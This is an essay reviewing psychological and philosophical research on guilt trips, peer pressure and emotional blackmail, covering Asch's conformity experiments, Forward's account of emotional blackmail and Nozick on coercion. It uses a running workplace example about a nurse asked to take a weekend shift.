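In the 1960s psychologists began to study whether people who have just done something wrong are more willing to do what someone asks. Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross published one of the best-known experiments in 1969. Participants played a teacher, and some gave a learner what they thought were electric shocks for making mistakes. Participants were then asked to make phone calls for a campaign called "Save the Redwoods". Those who thought they had given shocks were more likely to agree than the others.

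Other researchers got similar results by leading participants to lie to an experimenter or to knock over a student's carefully ordered index cards. In a field study by Regan, Williams and Sparling, the experimenter asked people to take his picture and then led them to think they had broken his camera. These people became more willing to help a stranger who had spilled some goods. Helping the stranger didn't benefit the camera's owner, so repaying the victim can't be the whole explanation.

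Guilt may not be the explanation either. In *Ameliorative helping and the transgression-compliance phenomenon*, Chilenski (1978) pointed out that most of these researchers never checked whether anyone felt guilty. Participants who gave shocks were following instructions, and those who broke equipment had an accident they couldn't have avoided, so they may have thought they had done nothing wrong. Chilenski ran an experiment that varied how responsible participants were for some harm and whether helping would undo it. Participants helped more when helping would undo the harm, but how responsible they were and how guilty they felt made no difference.

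The later evidence is more favourable to guilt. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) combined 47 results and found an average correlation of 0.26 between guilt and compliance. If researchers made half of a large group feel guilty, and half of the whole group then complied with a request, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that 63% of the guilty half complied, compared with 37% of the others. Correcting for imperfect measurement raises the estimate to 0.35. The review compared many features of the studies but found none that reliably made the effect larger or smaller.

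This effect is substantial, but it comes from guilt that people already feel, which many of the experiments produced by getting participants to do something that looked harmful. Someone using a guilt trip often has to produce the guilt by talking. *Guilt and Social Influence* (2000), a review of the research, describes guilt as naturally suited to influencing people, because it motivates action and because the people who matter to us can arouse it. Part of its evidence that guilt is powerful is people's own reports of changing their behaviour after someone made them feel guilty. These reports are useful, but people may remember the times they gave in better than the times they did not.

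### Guilt, anger and a speeding fine

Guilt about one thing can also affect a decision about something else. Gangemi, Rizzotto and colleagues, in *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty* (2025), asked 176 students to write about an event that had made them feel either guilty or angry. The students then imagined coming home to a speeding fine of €1,200. They could pay €800 at once, or appeal, with a one-third chance of paying nothing and a two-thirds chance of paying the full amount. The average cost is €800 either way. Of the guilty students, 78% chose to pay at once, while 70% of the angry ones chose to appeal. The guilty students also rated the fine as fairer, at 63 out of 100 on average compared with 38 for the angry students, although the fine had nothing to do with what they had written about.

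General caution can't explain how guilt affected choices in a study of 334 students by Gangemi and colleagues. The students read a story about a builder whose negligence leads to a €30,000 fine, which either the builder or an innocent architect has to pay. The choice was again between a smaller certain payment and a risky appeal, and students rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the certain payment) to 7 (strongly for the appeal). When the builder had to pay, students who had written about guilt gave average ratings between 1.3 and 2.6 in the different versions, while angry students and those who had written about something neutral gave average ratings between 3.4 and 4.5. When the architect had to pay, the guilty students no longer preferred the certain payment.

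Gangemi and colleagues conclude that guilty people choose whatever restores justice, including a gamble that might spare the victim. The claim about the gamble goes beyond their data, because when the architect had to pay, guilty students were no keener on the appeal than anyone else. The experiments do support the claim that guilt makes people readier to accept that a wrongdoer should pay, themselves included. Other psychologists have found that people who feel guilty and can't compensate their victim sometimes punish themselves. They named this the Dobby effect, after the house-elf in *Harry Potter*.

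Nobody in these experiments paid a real fine, so the result may not hold outside the laboratory. If it does, a colleague who wants Mara to take a weekend shift needn't make her feel guilty about the shift itself. If Mara already feels bad about snapping at the colleague on Tuesday, she may feel she deserves the extra work.

### When guilt trips fail

A guilt trip should fail when the target doesn't feel responsible. In the model, a let-down that Mara couldn't have prevented adds nothing to her guilt, and she may reasonably think the rota is the manager's problem. But in Chilenski's results, participants with little responsibility for the harm helped as much as the others, which is a reason not to rely too much on this prediction. Some people may help because somebody is in trouble, whoever caused it.

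Using guilt to gain compliance can also fail when the target notices it. If Mara realizes that her colleague is trying to make her feel guilty, she may get angry, and her anger may be fitting. Psychologists call this reactance, the anger and resistance people feel when they sense a threat to their freedom to choose. In the speeding-fine experiment, the angry students thought the penalty was unfair and wanted to contest it, which suggests that Mara's anger would make her less likely to comply. Pressing harder is risky, because very strong guilt can make people defensive, and they start to look desperately for justifications instead of making amends.

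Compliance also depends on the request. *Effects of positive and negative requests on compliance following transgression* (1974) found that people who had done something wrong were especially likely to agree to a socially desirable request, but no more likely than anyone else to agree to a negative one. The researchers suggest that wrongdoers comply when it makes them feel better about themselves. If they are right, Mara's colleague has a better chance of getting her to help a little girl than to lie to the manager about who worked on Saturday.

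The target may also find another way to make amends. Mara could offer the swap, apologise for Tuesday, or buy the girl a present. Any of these might relieve her guilt enough for her to refuse the shift comfortably, which is probably why people who use guilt trips are so quick to insist that only what they asked for will make amends.

Even when a guilt trip works, it may not help the relationship much. Muniak and Kulesza report that doing what the victim asks makes wrongdoers feel less guilty but doesn't restore their liking for the victim. Mara might take the shift and stop feeling guilty, but still like her colleague less than before. Since people feel guiltiest about hurting those they are close to, the same appeal may work less well next time.

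## Peer pressure: how the prospect of disapproval changes choices

If guilt doesn't get Mara to take the weekend shift, her colleague could tell her that everyone else at work thinks she should. She might then agree because they seem unlikely to all be wrong about what is fair, or because she doesn't want them to think badly of her. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished these two reasons for following a group in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Under informational influence, a person accepts what others say as evidence about the world. Under normative influence, which is called peer pressure when it comes from a group, a person does what others expect because meeting their expectations brings good feelings and disappointing them brings alienation.

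The two influences usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A teenager may praise a band because her friends love it, even though she dislikes it. A chess player may take an opponent's word about a rule without caring what the opponent thinks of him.

### When a group is good evidence

Informational influence is often sensible. Deutsch and Gerard point out that we learn from birth that other people's perceptions are frequently reliable, and they compare other people to a measuring instrument. If you thought one line was longer than another and an accurate instrument showed the opposite, you would probably reconsider because you trusted the measurement, not because you feared disapproval.

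A group's agreement is stronger evidence when its members made up their minds separately. Suppose Mara has no idea whether a staff meeting is on Tuesday or Wednesday, and five colleagues tell her it is on Wednesday. If each is right 80% of the time, each independent answer multiplies the odds in favour of Wednesday by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so five answers give odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. But if four colleagues are just repeating what the fifth told them, the odds are only 4 to 1.

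Mara may not be able to tell which influence is affecting her. She hears the same five people either way, and worrying about being the odd one out can make her doubt her own judgement. It is also more comfortable to think that her colleagues convinced her than that she was afraid of them.

### Asch's line experiments

The psychologist Solomon Asch tested what people do when a group contradicts something they can plainly see. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch. Only one student was a real participant, and he heard nearly all the others answer before his turn. Asch had told the others what to say, and in 12 of the 18 trials, called the critical trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer.

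In Asch's experiment, students who judged the lines without a group were wrong less than 1% of the time. The 123 participants who faced a group gave wrong answers in 36.8% of the critical trials. About a quarter of them never went along with the group, while some went along nearly every time. Nearly two thirds of the answers were correct, and Asch was just as interested in how people resist, although people often cite the experiment as proof that humans are conformists.

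Errors increased with the size of the group, but the increase largely stopped at three people. Participants were wrong 3.6% of the time when one person contradicted them, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. Larger groups of up to 15 produced error rates between 31% and 37%.

A single ally made much more difference. When one other person gave the correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9%, in a version where the group chose a moderately wrong line and a lone dissenter chose an even worse one. The dissenter's answer was no evidence for the correct line, so he probably helped by making it easier to disagree. When an accurate ally joined the majority halfway through, errors rose to about the level of participants who had never had an ally. They rose less when he left the room, supposedly to see the dean.

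### What the participants thought they were doing

Many participants interviewed for Asch's (1956) *Studies of Independence and Conformity* said they had worried that something was wrong with them and that the others would notice. One "felt like a silly fool". Of 47 participants asked, 40% said they had doubted their own eyesight. Some had tried to see what the group saw, including one who "tried to shrink the line mentally". A very few insisted to the end that all their answers had looked right to them.

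Interviewers also asked 58 participants how many times they had gone along with the others against their own first choice. Almost everyone who had done so gave too low a number, and the average underestimate was four answers out of 12. Asch suspected that most of them were unwilling to admit it, though he thought some were really confused. Either way, someone who says that a group didn't influence them may be wrong.

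Letting people answer privately can help separate the two influences, because it should remove most of the fear of disapproval without changing the evidence. When Asch had 14 participants write their answers down while the rest of the group spoke aloud, the error rate fell to 12.5%. This suggests that normative influence caused most of the errors in the original experiment. However, 13 of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's, so even the written answers weren't fully private.

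Deutsch and Gerard found a smaller difference. Over 24 critical trials of judging lines, their students made an average of 7.08 errors when they sat with the group and 5.92 when they sat in separate booths and pressed buttons. Many of those in booths hadn't realised that nobody could identify their answers, which may explain the small difference. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* also criticises this kind of comparison, because it usually involves different people and because answering privately while everyone else answers publicly is unusual. It would be better to have the same people answer both ways.

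Another of Deutsch and Gerard's experiments gives clearer evidence of normative influence. They kept the booths but promised theatre tickets to the five groups that made the fewest errors. The students' errors more than doubled, to an average of 12.47. Seven of these 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members, while none of the students without a prize did. They seem to have felt that loyalty meant agreeing with the group, even though their wrong answers made it less likely to win the tickets. Normative influence may not explain the whole increase, because the prize gave everybody a reason to try hard and so might also have made the others seem more trustworthy.

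Students made far fewer errors when they committed to an answer first. Among those who sat with the group, students who wrote down their own judgement before learning the others' answers made an average of 1.67 errors, compared with 7.08 for those who didn't. Deutsch and Gerard thought that these students felt pressure to be consistent with themselves, and that this counteracted the pressure from the group.

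### Do the results hold up?

Asch's result has replicated well, although the amount of conformity varies. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. On average, people went along with the group in 29% of critical trials, and in 25% when the researchers copied Asch's method closely. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%.

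Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. It was higher in countries with more collectivist values, where people are expected to put the goals of their family or group ahead of their own. The comparison between countries is less reliable than the overall average, because 97 of the experiments were American and ten countries had only one each.

Bond and Smith found no significant difference between experiments in which the group would learn the participant's answer and those in which it wouldn't. This counts against a large effect of privacy. But only 14 experiments kept the answers from the group, and experiments can differ in many other ways, so I would also give some weight to Asch's direct comparison.

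Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on a Swiss university campus. Each sat with five people working for the researchers. Participants who weren't paid for accuracy went along with the group's wrong answers 33% of the time. Paying others one Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered the rate to 25%. But someone who conformed in all six trials in which the group answered wrongly lost only six francs, and participants may have preferred losing that to looking foolish.

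Earlier studies disagreed about how payment affects conformity. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues that Franzen and Mader describe, the chance of winning $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The study had only 90 participants, but the pattern makes sense. Money gives you a reason to ignore the group when you can see the answer yourself, but when you can't, other people may be your best evidence, so wanting to be right should make you rely on them more.

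Franzen and Mader also asked participants political questions after the rest of the group had answered. When the group said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said they shouldn't. Across five such questions the average difference was 38 percentage points, about what we would expect if 38% of answers simply followed the group. The questions were mild and many participants had probably never thought about them, so people may be harder to sway on issues they care about. Intelligence and self-esteem didn't reliably predict who conformed when judging the lines. People who were more open to new experiences conformed less, but Franzen and Mader want that result replicated before relying on it.

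### Why disapproval matters so much

Nobody in Asch's experiment threatened the participants, and Asch had told the rest of the group not to look directly at them or act surprised. The participants imagined the disapproval themselves, and that was enough to make many of them deny what they could see.

Studies of ostracism help explain why. In Cyberball, a computer game psychologists use to study exclusion, a participant throws a virtual ball with players who seem to be other people. The computer controls these players, and after a while they stop throwing the ball to the participant. Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues (2015), in *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, combined 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants and found an average effect of more than 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Its size didn't depend on the participants' age, gender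 or country, or on the number of players.

Being excluded can upset people even in a trivial game with strangers. *Facial Temperature Responses to Ostracism in Women* reports that women's average rating for negative feelings was 1.58 after the other players included them and 4.32 after the others excluded them. The women thought they had received about 36% of the throws when included and about 1% when excluded. In another experiment, reported in *Rapid heartbeat, but dry palms*, excluded players were angrier and less happy, and felt that they belonged less and had less control.

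These experiments measure how people feel after a group has excluded them, whereas peer pressure works on people who want to avoid exclusion. But people who know how unpleasant it is to be ignored may try to avoid it even when it is unlikely to happen. Someone who has already been left out may also be angry at the group and stop trying to please it, so the threat of rejection may influence people more than rejection itself.

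### Adolescents, adults and risk

Parents usually worry about peer pressure because they think it leads teenagers to take risks. The psychologists Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg tested this in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005). They had 306 people answer questions about risk and play a computer driving game, and randomly assigned them to do so either alone or with two others of the same age. The participants were adolescents aged 13 to 16, youths aged 18 to 22, and adults aged 24 and over.

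With peers present, participants took more risks and paid more attention to the benefits of risky behaviour than to its costs. The effect was stronger among adolescents and youths than among adults. In a driving game, adolescents took about twice as many risks with peers present, youths took about 50% more, and adults took no more than when alone.

Later experiments have been less consistent. *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*, a review, describes another driving game in which only adolescents took more risks when peers were watching. But Haddad, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, found that when participants were observed, adolescents took more risks than adults only if the gambles were very risky. Adults were more likely than adolescents to follow peers' advice to take such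 gambles. *Explore with Me* found that adolescents took fewer risks when a peer was watching, although they explored their options more. Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Peer Presence Effect … only Present in Males?*, also describe the earlier findings as mixed.

A later meta-analysis of 53 reports, with more than 5,000 participants, found that being watched by peers increases adolescents' risk-taking by 0.16 standard deviations on average. The effect was small and varied a lot between studies. Peers do seem to make adolescents take more risks sometimes, but the doubling in the original driving game was unusually large.

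It is also unclear how much of this is peer pressure. A friend in the room may make the risk seem more fun without disapproving of caution. Teenagers could also be learning from each other. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, 563 people rated how risky everyday situations were, saw how other people had supposedly rated them, and then rated them again. Participants of all ages moved their ratings towards the ones they saw, and younger participants moved further. Some may have wanted to fit in, but others probably took the ratings as evidence about the risk.

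### How much disapproval would change Mara's answer?

Leaving guilt aside, Mara would still be 30 points worse off if she took the shift. Suppose that each of her five colleagues' disapproval would cost her 8 points. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that each of them would disapprove of her refusing, the expected cost is

5 × 0.5 × 8 = 20 points.

This is less than 30, so she refuses. If the colleague who wants the weekend off persuades her that all five would certainly disapprove, the expected loss is 5 × 1 × 8 = 40 points, and she takes the shift. She would take it at any probability above 75%, since 5 × 0.75 × 8 = 30.

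The colleague could bring this about by making the others disapprove of Mara. She might tell them that Mara won't help a little girl who wants her mother at a swimming competition, without mentioning that Mara worked the last two weekends. If they believe her, Mara is right to expect their disapproval, even though she doesn't deserve it.

It would be easier to change only what Mara believes. The colleague could say, "Everyone's a bit disappointed in you," when nobody else has thought about it. Mara's expected loss is then 40 points even if the real chance of disapproval is zero. This is still peer pressure as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, since convincing someone that their friends will disapprove is enough. If the colleague threatened to end her own friendship with Mara, that would be emotional blackmail.

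This calculation simplifies by counting every colleague equally. In Asch's experiments, a fourth or fifth opponent added little to the pressure. If the same is true at work, the colleague may not need to convince Mara that everyone disapproves, because disapproval from three people might be nearly as effective as disapproval from five.

### When peer pressure fails

One ally can be enough to help someone resist the pressure. Suppose Mara thinks all five colleagues disapprove, and then one tells her that three weekends in a row is too many. The other four people's disapproval would still count for 4 × 8 = 32 points against refusing, so by this calculation she would still take the shift. But in Asch's experiments, an ally reduced errors by far more than removing one opponent would. An ally probably also makes the remaining disapproval easier to bear, because Mara no longer has to wonder what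 is wrong with her. If each remaining person's disapproval now counts for 7 points instead of 8, the total is 28, and she refuses. She should be careful about relying on the ally, though, because Asch's participants gave in again when theirs changed sides.

Privacy helps if it keeps the group from finding out. If Mara can tell the manager in confidence that she isn't available, there might be only a 10% chance that any given colleague finds out and disapproves. Her expected loss is then 5 × 0.1 × 8 = 4 points. This is probably why someone who wants to use peer pressure would ask her in the staff room, in front of everybody.

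The pressure also depends on whose opinion Mara cares about. In the American experiments in Bond and Smith's review, people conformed less to groups they didn't see themselves as part of. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a similar result among students in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Age can matter too. In *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*, young adults changed their risk ratings more in response to adults' opinions than to teenagers'. The review of driving games also reports that adolescents stopped taking extra risks when the group included a slightly older adult or their mother was there. Mara might feel differently about refusing if she thought about the nurses on another ward, who never work more than two weekends in a row and would think she was mad to consider a third.

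Finally, Mara could check whether her colleagues really disapprove. Asch's participants couldn't check during the experiment, and all of them misjudged the group, because the others didn't believe the answers they were giving. Some participants suspected that the others were just copying the first person to answer. This gave those who stayed independent a reason to trust their own eyes, but many others suspected the same thing and gave in anyway.

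People can also unintentionally mislead each other about what they think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Each of Mara's colleagues may privately think that the woman with the swimming daughter asks for too many favours, but each has always agreed to cover for her for fear that the others would disapprove if they refused. Every time one of them agrees, the rest take it as further evidence that everyone expects them to agree.

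Mara could find this out by asking them one at a time. If she asked them all together, each might again say what they think the others want to hear. If only two of the five disapprove, she would lose 16 points by refusing and can comfortably say no. If all five disapprove because they have heard only half the story, she can tell them about the last two weekends. If they know the whole story and still disapprove, she has to decide whether they have a good reason.

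## Emotional blackmail: how affection is turned into a threat

Mara might ask around and find that nobody minds her refusing the shift except the colleague who wants the weekend off. That colleague can still say, "Fine, but don't expect me to be there for you," and barely speak to Mara for a month. This is emotional blackmail because the colleague has made her goodwill depend on Mara taking the shift.

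The phrase "emotional blackmail" dates to at least 1947, when Fritz Redl used it in an article on school discipline to describe one way teachers control a class. It became popular after the American therapist Susan Forward published *Emotional Blackmail* in 1997.

### Forward's account

Forward defines emotional blackmail as manipulation in which someone close to us threatens, directly or indirectly, to punish us if we don't do what they want. Liz, one of the people in Forward's book, told her husband she was going to take a class one night a week. He said she could do as she liked, but she shouldn't expect him to be waiting when she got home. He was always there for her, he said, so why couldn't she be there for him? Liz knew this made no sense, but she felt selfish and asked for her registration fee back.

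Forward thinks blackmailers rely on fear, obligation and guilt, which she shortens to FOG because she thinks they also stop people from seeing what is going on. Liz might fear that her husband will become distant, feel that she owes him something for always being there, and feel guilty about going out. Her guilt would work much as it does in a guilt trip, but a guilt trip needn't involve a threat.

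Publishers Weekly's 1997 review of the book *Emotional Blackmail* lists six steps: demand, resistance, pressure, threats, compliance and repetition. In Mara's case, the colleague asks for the weekend off and Mara says no. The colleague calls her selfish, then hints that the friendship is over. Mara gives in. The colleague now knows that these tactics work and can use them the next time she wants a weekend off.

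Forward also describes four types of blackmailer. Punishers say what they want and what will happen if they don't get it. Self-punishers threaten to harm themselves. Sufferers look miserable, leave the other person to work out why, and blame them for not fixing it. Tantalizers promise something wonderful but keep setting tests. For example, Forward's client Sarah had a boyfriend, Frank, who invited her to his cabin for a romantic weekend and handed her a paintbrush. After a day of painting, he brought out a diamond ring and said he had needed to know she was a good sport. The tests continued after the engagement. When Sarah didn't want to look after his sister's children one weekend, he wondered aloud whether they should call off the wedding. When she talked about expanding her business, he took it as a lack of commitment, and she put the expansion on hold.

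These types describe tactics better than they describe people. When Kim, another person in the book, asked her boss for help with a big project, he combined a tantalizer's promise with a punisher's threat. He reminded her that he was considering her for a promotion, then added that he might have to reconsider if she preferred to spend time with her children.

Forward's account rests on clinical cases, so it is much better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is or where it leads. Therapists mostly see people whose relationships have gone badly, and few people would seek help because a friend sulked briefly. It is therefore hard to accept her claim that emotional blackmail always comes before more serious attempts at control. Her ten-question checklist is also too broad. One question is whether important people in your life regularly assume that you will give in to them.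 A single yes to any question is supposed to show that you are a target, which would include most parents of teenagers. The anthropologist Daniel Miller has complained that popular psychology uses the idea of emotional blackmail as an excuse for ignoring other people's feelings.

### Threats, warnings, hurt and boundaries

It isn't always easy to tell emotional blackmail from things that friends and partners ought to be able to say. Much of the philosophical work on threats starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the simplified version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the colleague coerces Mara into not refusing if:

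1. the colleague wants to stop Mara from refusing;
2. she tells Mara that, if Mara refuses, she will do something that makes refusing less attractive;
3. Mara believes her;
4. Mara doesn't refuse;
5. part of Mara's reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

A warning can meet most of these conditions. Nozick considers an employer who says that the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and has decided to close only to deter workers from voting for the union. It is a warning if the employer would close anyway and just wants the workers to know. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's essay, points out that the difficult case is an employer who really would close but announces it to influence the vote. Nozick answers that the employer's reason for closing matters, not the reason for mentioning it. A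 teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail is giving a warning, because although she hopes to change his behaviour, she wouldn't fail him in order to change it.

Suppose Mara's colleague says, "If you say no, I'll be horrible to work with next week. I'm always like that when I'm disappointed." She might be predicting her mood truthfully. But a person has more control over a bad mood than a teacher has over whether a student fails an exam, and the colleague may make little effort to cheer up because her moods have been useful to her. Her statement is a warning if she adds that this is her own problem and tries to be civil, but a threat if she makes no such effort because she wants Mara to regret refusing.

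An honest report of hurt tells someone how you feel without attaching a penalty. Tom, in Forward's book, rang his mother to say he and his wife would be travelling over Christmas. She nearly cried, said he would ruin the holiday for everyone, and asked how many Christmases he thought she had left. Her sadness was probably real, and a son might want to know about it. Whether it was also a threat depends on what she would have done if he had gone, which Tom never found out because he cancelled the trip. Forward suggests looking at how people behave when they don't get their way. Someone who openly says they are disappointed and wish you would change your mind is less worrying than someone who retreats into an angry silence.

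To set a boundary is to say what you will not take part in or put up with. In a similar example from Nozick, someone says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." You may well stop talking, but Nozick doesn't think you have been coerced, because carrying on would leave you unheard but no worse off. Similarly, someone who says "I'll leave the room if you shout at me" takes away only your chance to shout at them.

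A much harder case is a man who tells his girlfriend that he will leave her if she keeps having dinner with her ex-boyfriend. He is free to end the relationship, and it would hardly be kinder to leave without telling her why. On Nozick's test, he is threatening her if he would leave only to punish her, but not if he would leave because the dinners make him unhappy. But a demand can be sincere and still unreasonable, as when a man truly can't live with a woman who has any friends at all. Medical Xpress (2023), in an article on telling boundaries from coercive control, emphasizes negotiation and willingness to compromise. By that standard, he is probably trying to solve a problem if he would be content to meet the ex-boyfriend or to hear about the dinners beforehand, but probably not if each concession leads to a new rule.

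### What is the baseline of a friendship?

The hearing-aid example shows that a threat has to leave a person worse off. Nozick's baseline for this comparison is what he calls the normal or expected course of events. A robber who says "your money or your life" proposes to make you worse off than you would normally be if you kept your money. A travel agent who won't give you a holiday unless you pay leaves you no worse off if you refuse.

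"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In an example from Nozick, a slave owner beats a slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick thinks we should use whichever comparison point the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

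Much milder versions of this problem come up between friends, and the baseline should be how a friend ought to behave. Suppose Mara's colleague has gone cold after every refusal for years. If the baseline were how the colleague usually behaves, "Take the shift and we'll be fine" would look like an offer to treat her better than usual. That can't be right, because anyone could then turn their threats into offers by carrying them out often enough.

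But it is hard to say what a friend is entitled to. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer thinks a proposal is a threat if it would make someone worse off than they ought to be, which often depends on their rights. Mara has no right to her colleague's affection, and friends are allowed to drift apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mentions that Wertheimer accepts several baselines, depending on what is at issue. So one could judge the colleague by the standards of friendship, which surely include not punishing a friend for a reasonable refusal.

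Ordinary blackmail suggests another answer. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry by Kiener, gives the example of someone who threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but on some accounts it is wrong to use it as a lever for an unrelated demand. In the same way, the colleague may see less of Mara if she no longer likes her, but she shouldn't make her friendship depend on a weekend shift. This explains why the threat is wrong without assuming that anyone has a right to be liked.

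Even so, the colleague probably hasn't coerced Mara. Wertheimer also requires that the victim have no reasonable choice but to give in, and most people can put up with a month of silence from a colleague. Some philosophers therefore classify emotional blackmail as manipulative pressure that falls short of coercion. The same kind of threat can become coercive when the stakes are higher. One of Forward's examples is "If you leave me, you'll never see your kids again," and few parents would think they had a real choice.

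### Moral blackmail

Mara could escape a threat of coldness by ceasing to care whether her colleague likes her. She couldn't so easily escape moral blackmail, which the philosopher Simon Keller defines in *Moral Blackmail and the Family* (2016) as a wrongful strategy of forcing someone to do something by arranging her circumstances so that it would be morally wrong for her to do anything else.

*Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons* (Lai, 2024) adapts an example from Keller in which I want to go on holiday without my dog, and you refuse to look after it. I leave the dog on your doorstep and go, knowing that you won't let it die. In another example, an official who wants to cut teachers' pay announces the cut just before the exams, because the teachers won't strike when their pupils need them most.

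These tactics can work even on someone who has the facts right. Checking the facts helps with a typical guilt trip, where the guilt is out of proportion to them, but here the dog really will starve if you leave it there. Suppose Mara's colleague leaves mid-shift for the swimming competition, when nobody but Mara can look after the patients. Mara would be right to feel guilty if she went home. Lai remarks that moral blackmail works only on people who are willing to do the right thing, and that it rewards the person who isn't.

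Keller thinks moral blackmail is common in families, where it helps sustain the expectation that women and girls will do most of the caring. If a brother stops visiting their ill father, his sister may have to choose between doing all the work and leaving her father alone. Keller argues that policy makers do something similar when they withdraw public care knowing that relatives will step in. Keller's *Fiduciary Duties and Moral Blackmail* extends the idea to professionals, who can acquire moral obligations to a client beyond their formal duties.

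Changing what someone ought to do isn't always blackmail. Lai discusses environmental activists who chained themselves to a railway line used for exporting coal, so that the trains couldn't run without injuring them. Lai assumes that the company already had a duty to stop exporting coal, and argues that the activists only gave it a further reason to do so. If Mara had promised to work on Saturday, it likewise wouldn't be blackmail for her colleague to tell her that a patient was relying on her. But most moral blackmailers would say that the other person ought to have helped anyway. The absent brother, for example, may sincerely believe that caring is a daughter's job.

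Threats of suicide can combine emotional and moral blackmail. WomensLaw describes abusive partners who say they will kill themselves if the other person leaves, and treats this as both a very serious threat and a form of abuse. The person who hears it may feel that leaving would be wrong. But the duty to help someone in danger doesn't require staying in a relationship with them, and calling the emergency services is usually a better way to help.

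### Why giving in can be reasonable once and ruinous as a policy

Suppose a month of coldness would make Mara worse off by 60 points, and taking the shift would make her worse off by 30. Leaving guilt and the other colleagues aside, she should compare 30 with 60 multiplied by the probability that her colleague will carry out the threat. If she thinks this is 40% likely, she loses 0.4 × 60 = 24 points on average by refusing, so she refuses. If she thinks it is 70% likely, she loses 42 on average by refusing, so she gives in. The threat works whenever she puts the probability above 50%. A colleague who went silent last time may not need to state the threat, because Mara may already expect the same response.

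If Mara is certain that the threat is real, giving in saves her 30 points. But if she gives in to ten such demands, she loses 300 points, five times the loss she feared from her colleague's coldness. If she had refused the first time, her colleague might have sulked for a month and then started asking someone else, and Mara would have lost 60. Even if it had taken four refusals and four months of sulking to end the demands, she would have lost only 240.

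Her mistake is to consider each demand separately. If giving in today leads to just two more demands that she also meets, she loses 90 points, not 30. The later losses are easy to overlook because the coldness would start tomorrow, while nobody has made the later demands yet.

Refusing isn't always the better policy, though. If the colleague never learned, and punished all ten refusals with a separate month of coldness, Mara would lose 600 points by refusing. She would lose less by giving in, but she would have to ask whether keeping the friendship was worth 300 points to her. Forward advised a woman whose husband got worse as she stood up to him that a relationship isn't worth keeping if it survives only while one person stays in the role of victim.

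### How both people learn the pattern

Forward thinks that most people who use emotional blackmail are frightened of not getting what they want and don't realise how painful it is. The psychologist Gerald Patterson's theory of coercive family processes offers an explanation of how people could use such an effective tactic without planning it. Patterson uses "coercive" more broadly than Nozick does, for any unpleasant behaviour that gets other people to back down.

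Suppose a father tells his son to turn off the television. The boy screams until his father gives up, then stops. The boy has escaped the demand and the father has escaped the screaming, so both are more likely to do the same next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, where a behaviour becomes more likely because it ends something unpleasant. *Bidirectional associations between parental negativity and child externalising problems* describes the result as a cycle in which parent and child keep provoking each other until one of them gives in.

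The same thing could happen to Mara and her colleague. When the colleague goes silent, Mara gives in and the silence ends. Both get immediate relief from doing what will cause the next round. The pattern could also get worse. If Mara holds out for two weeks before giving in, her colleague learns that it takes two weeks of silence, not a few days. *Changes in coercive parenting and child externalizing behavior across COVID-19* likewise suggests that negative reinforcement can make these exchanges more intense.

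Patterson's theory is about parents and children, and there is less evidence about other relationships. *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?* cites a study of couples aged 14 to 18 in which boys were more often violent if the couple reported giving in more. This finding fits the theory, but the study didn't examine whether giving in had rewarded anyone's hostility. People may also give in more often to a partner who is already violent.

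### Parents who withdraw affection

Researchers have studied conditional affection mainly in parents. "Conditional regard" is affection that depends on a child meeting the parent's expectations, and "psychological control" is pressure through guilt, shame or the withdrawal of love. In a typical questionnaire item, from *Planting the seed*, people report whether their main caregiver showed them less affection than usual when they got a bad grade.

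*Parenting Styles and Internalizing Symptoms in Adolescence*, a systematic review, found that adolescents whose parents used more psychological control tended to have more anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. The effects were small or moderate. Even a moderate correlation, conventionally about 0.3, would account for only 9% of the differences in symptoms between adolescents. Many children of controlling parents therefore don't have these symptoms, and many depressed adolescents have parents who aren't controlling.

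A correlation also can't show that the parents caused the symptoms. An anxious or aggressive child may drive a parent to use guilt, and *Bidirectional Effects between Parenting and Aggressive Child Behavior* cites a study in which children's aggression predicted more psychological control later. Something else, such as poverty or a parent's depression, could affect both parent and child. Following families over time helps, but *Development of internalizing symptoms during adolescence in three countries* reports that psychological control predicted increases in symptoms in one such study but not in another. These studies may disagree partly because families differ. *The direction of effects between parenting and adolescent affective well-being*, which asked adolescents about their parents' behaviour in everyday life, concluded that the direction of influence varies from family to family.

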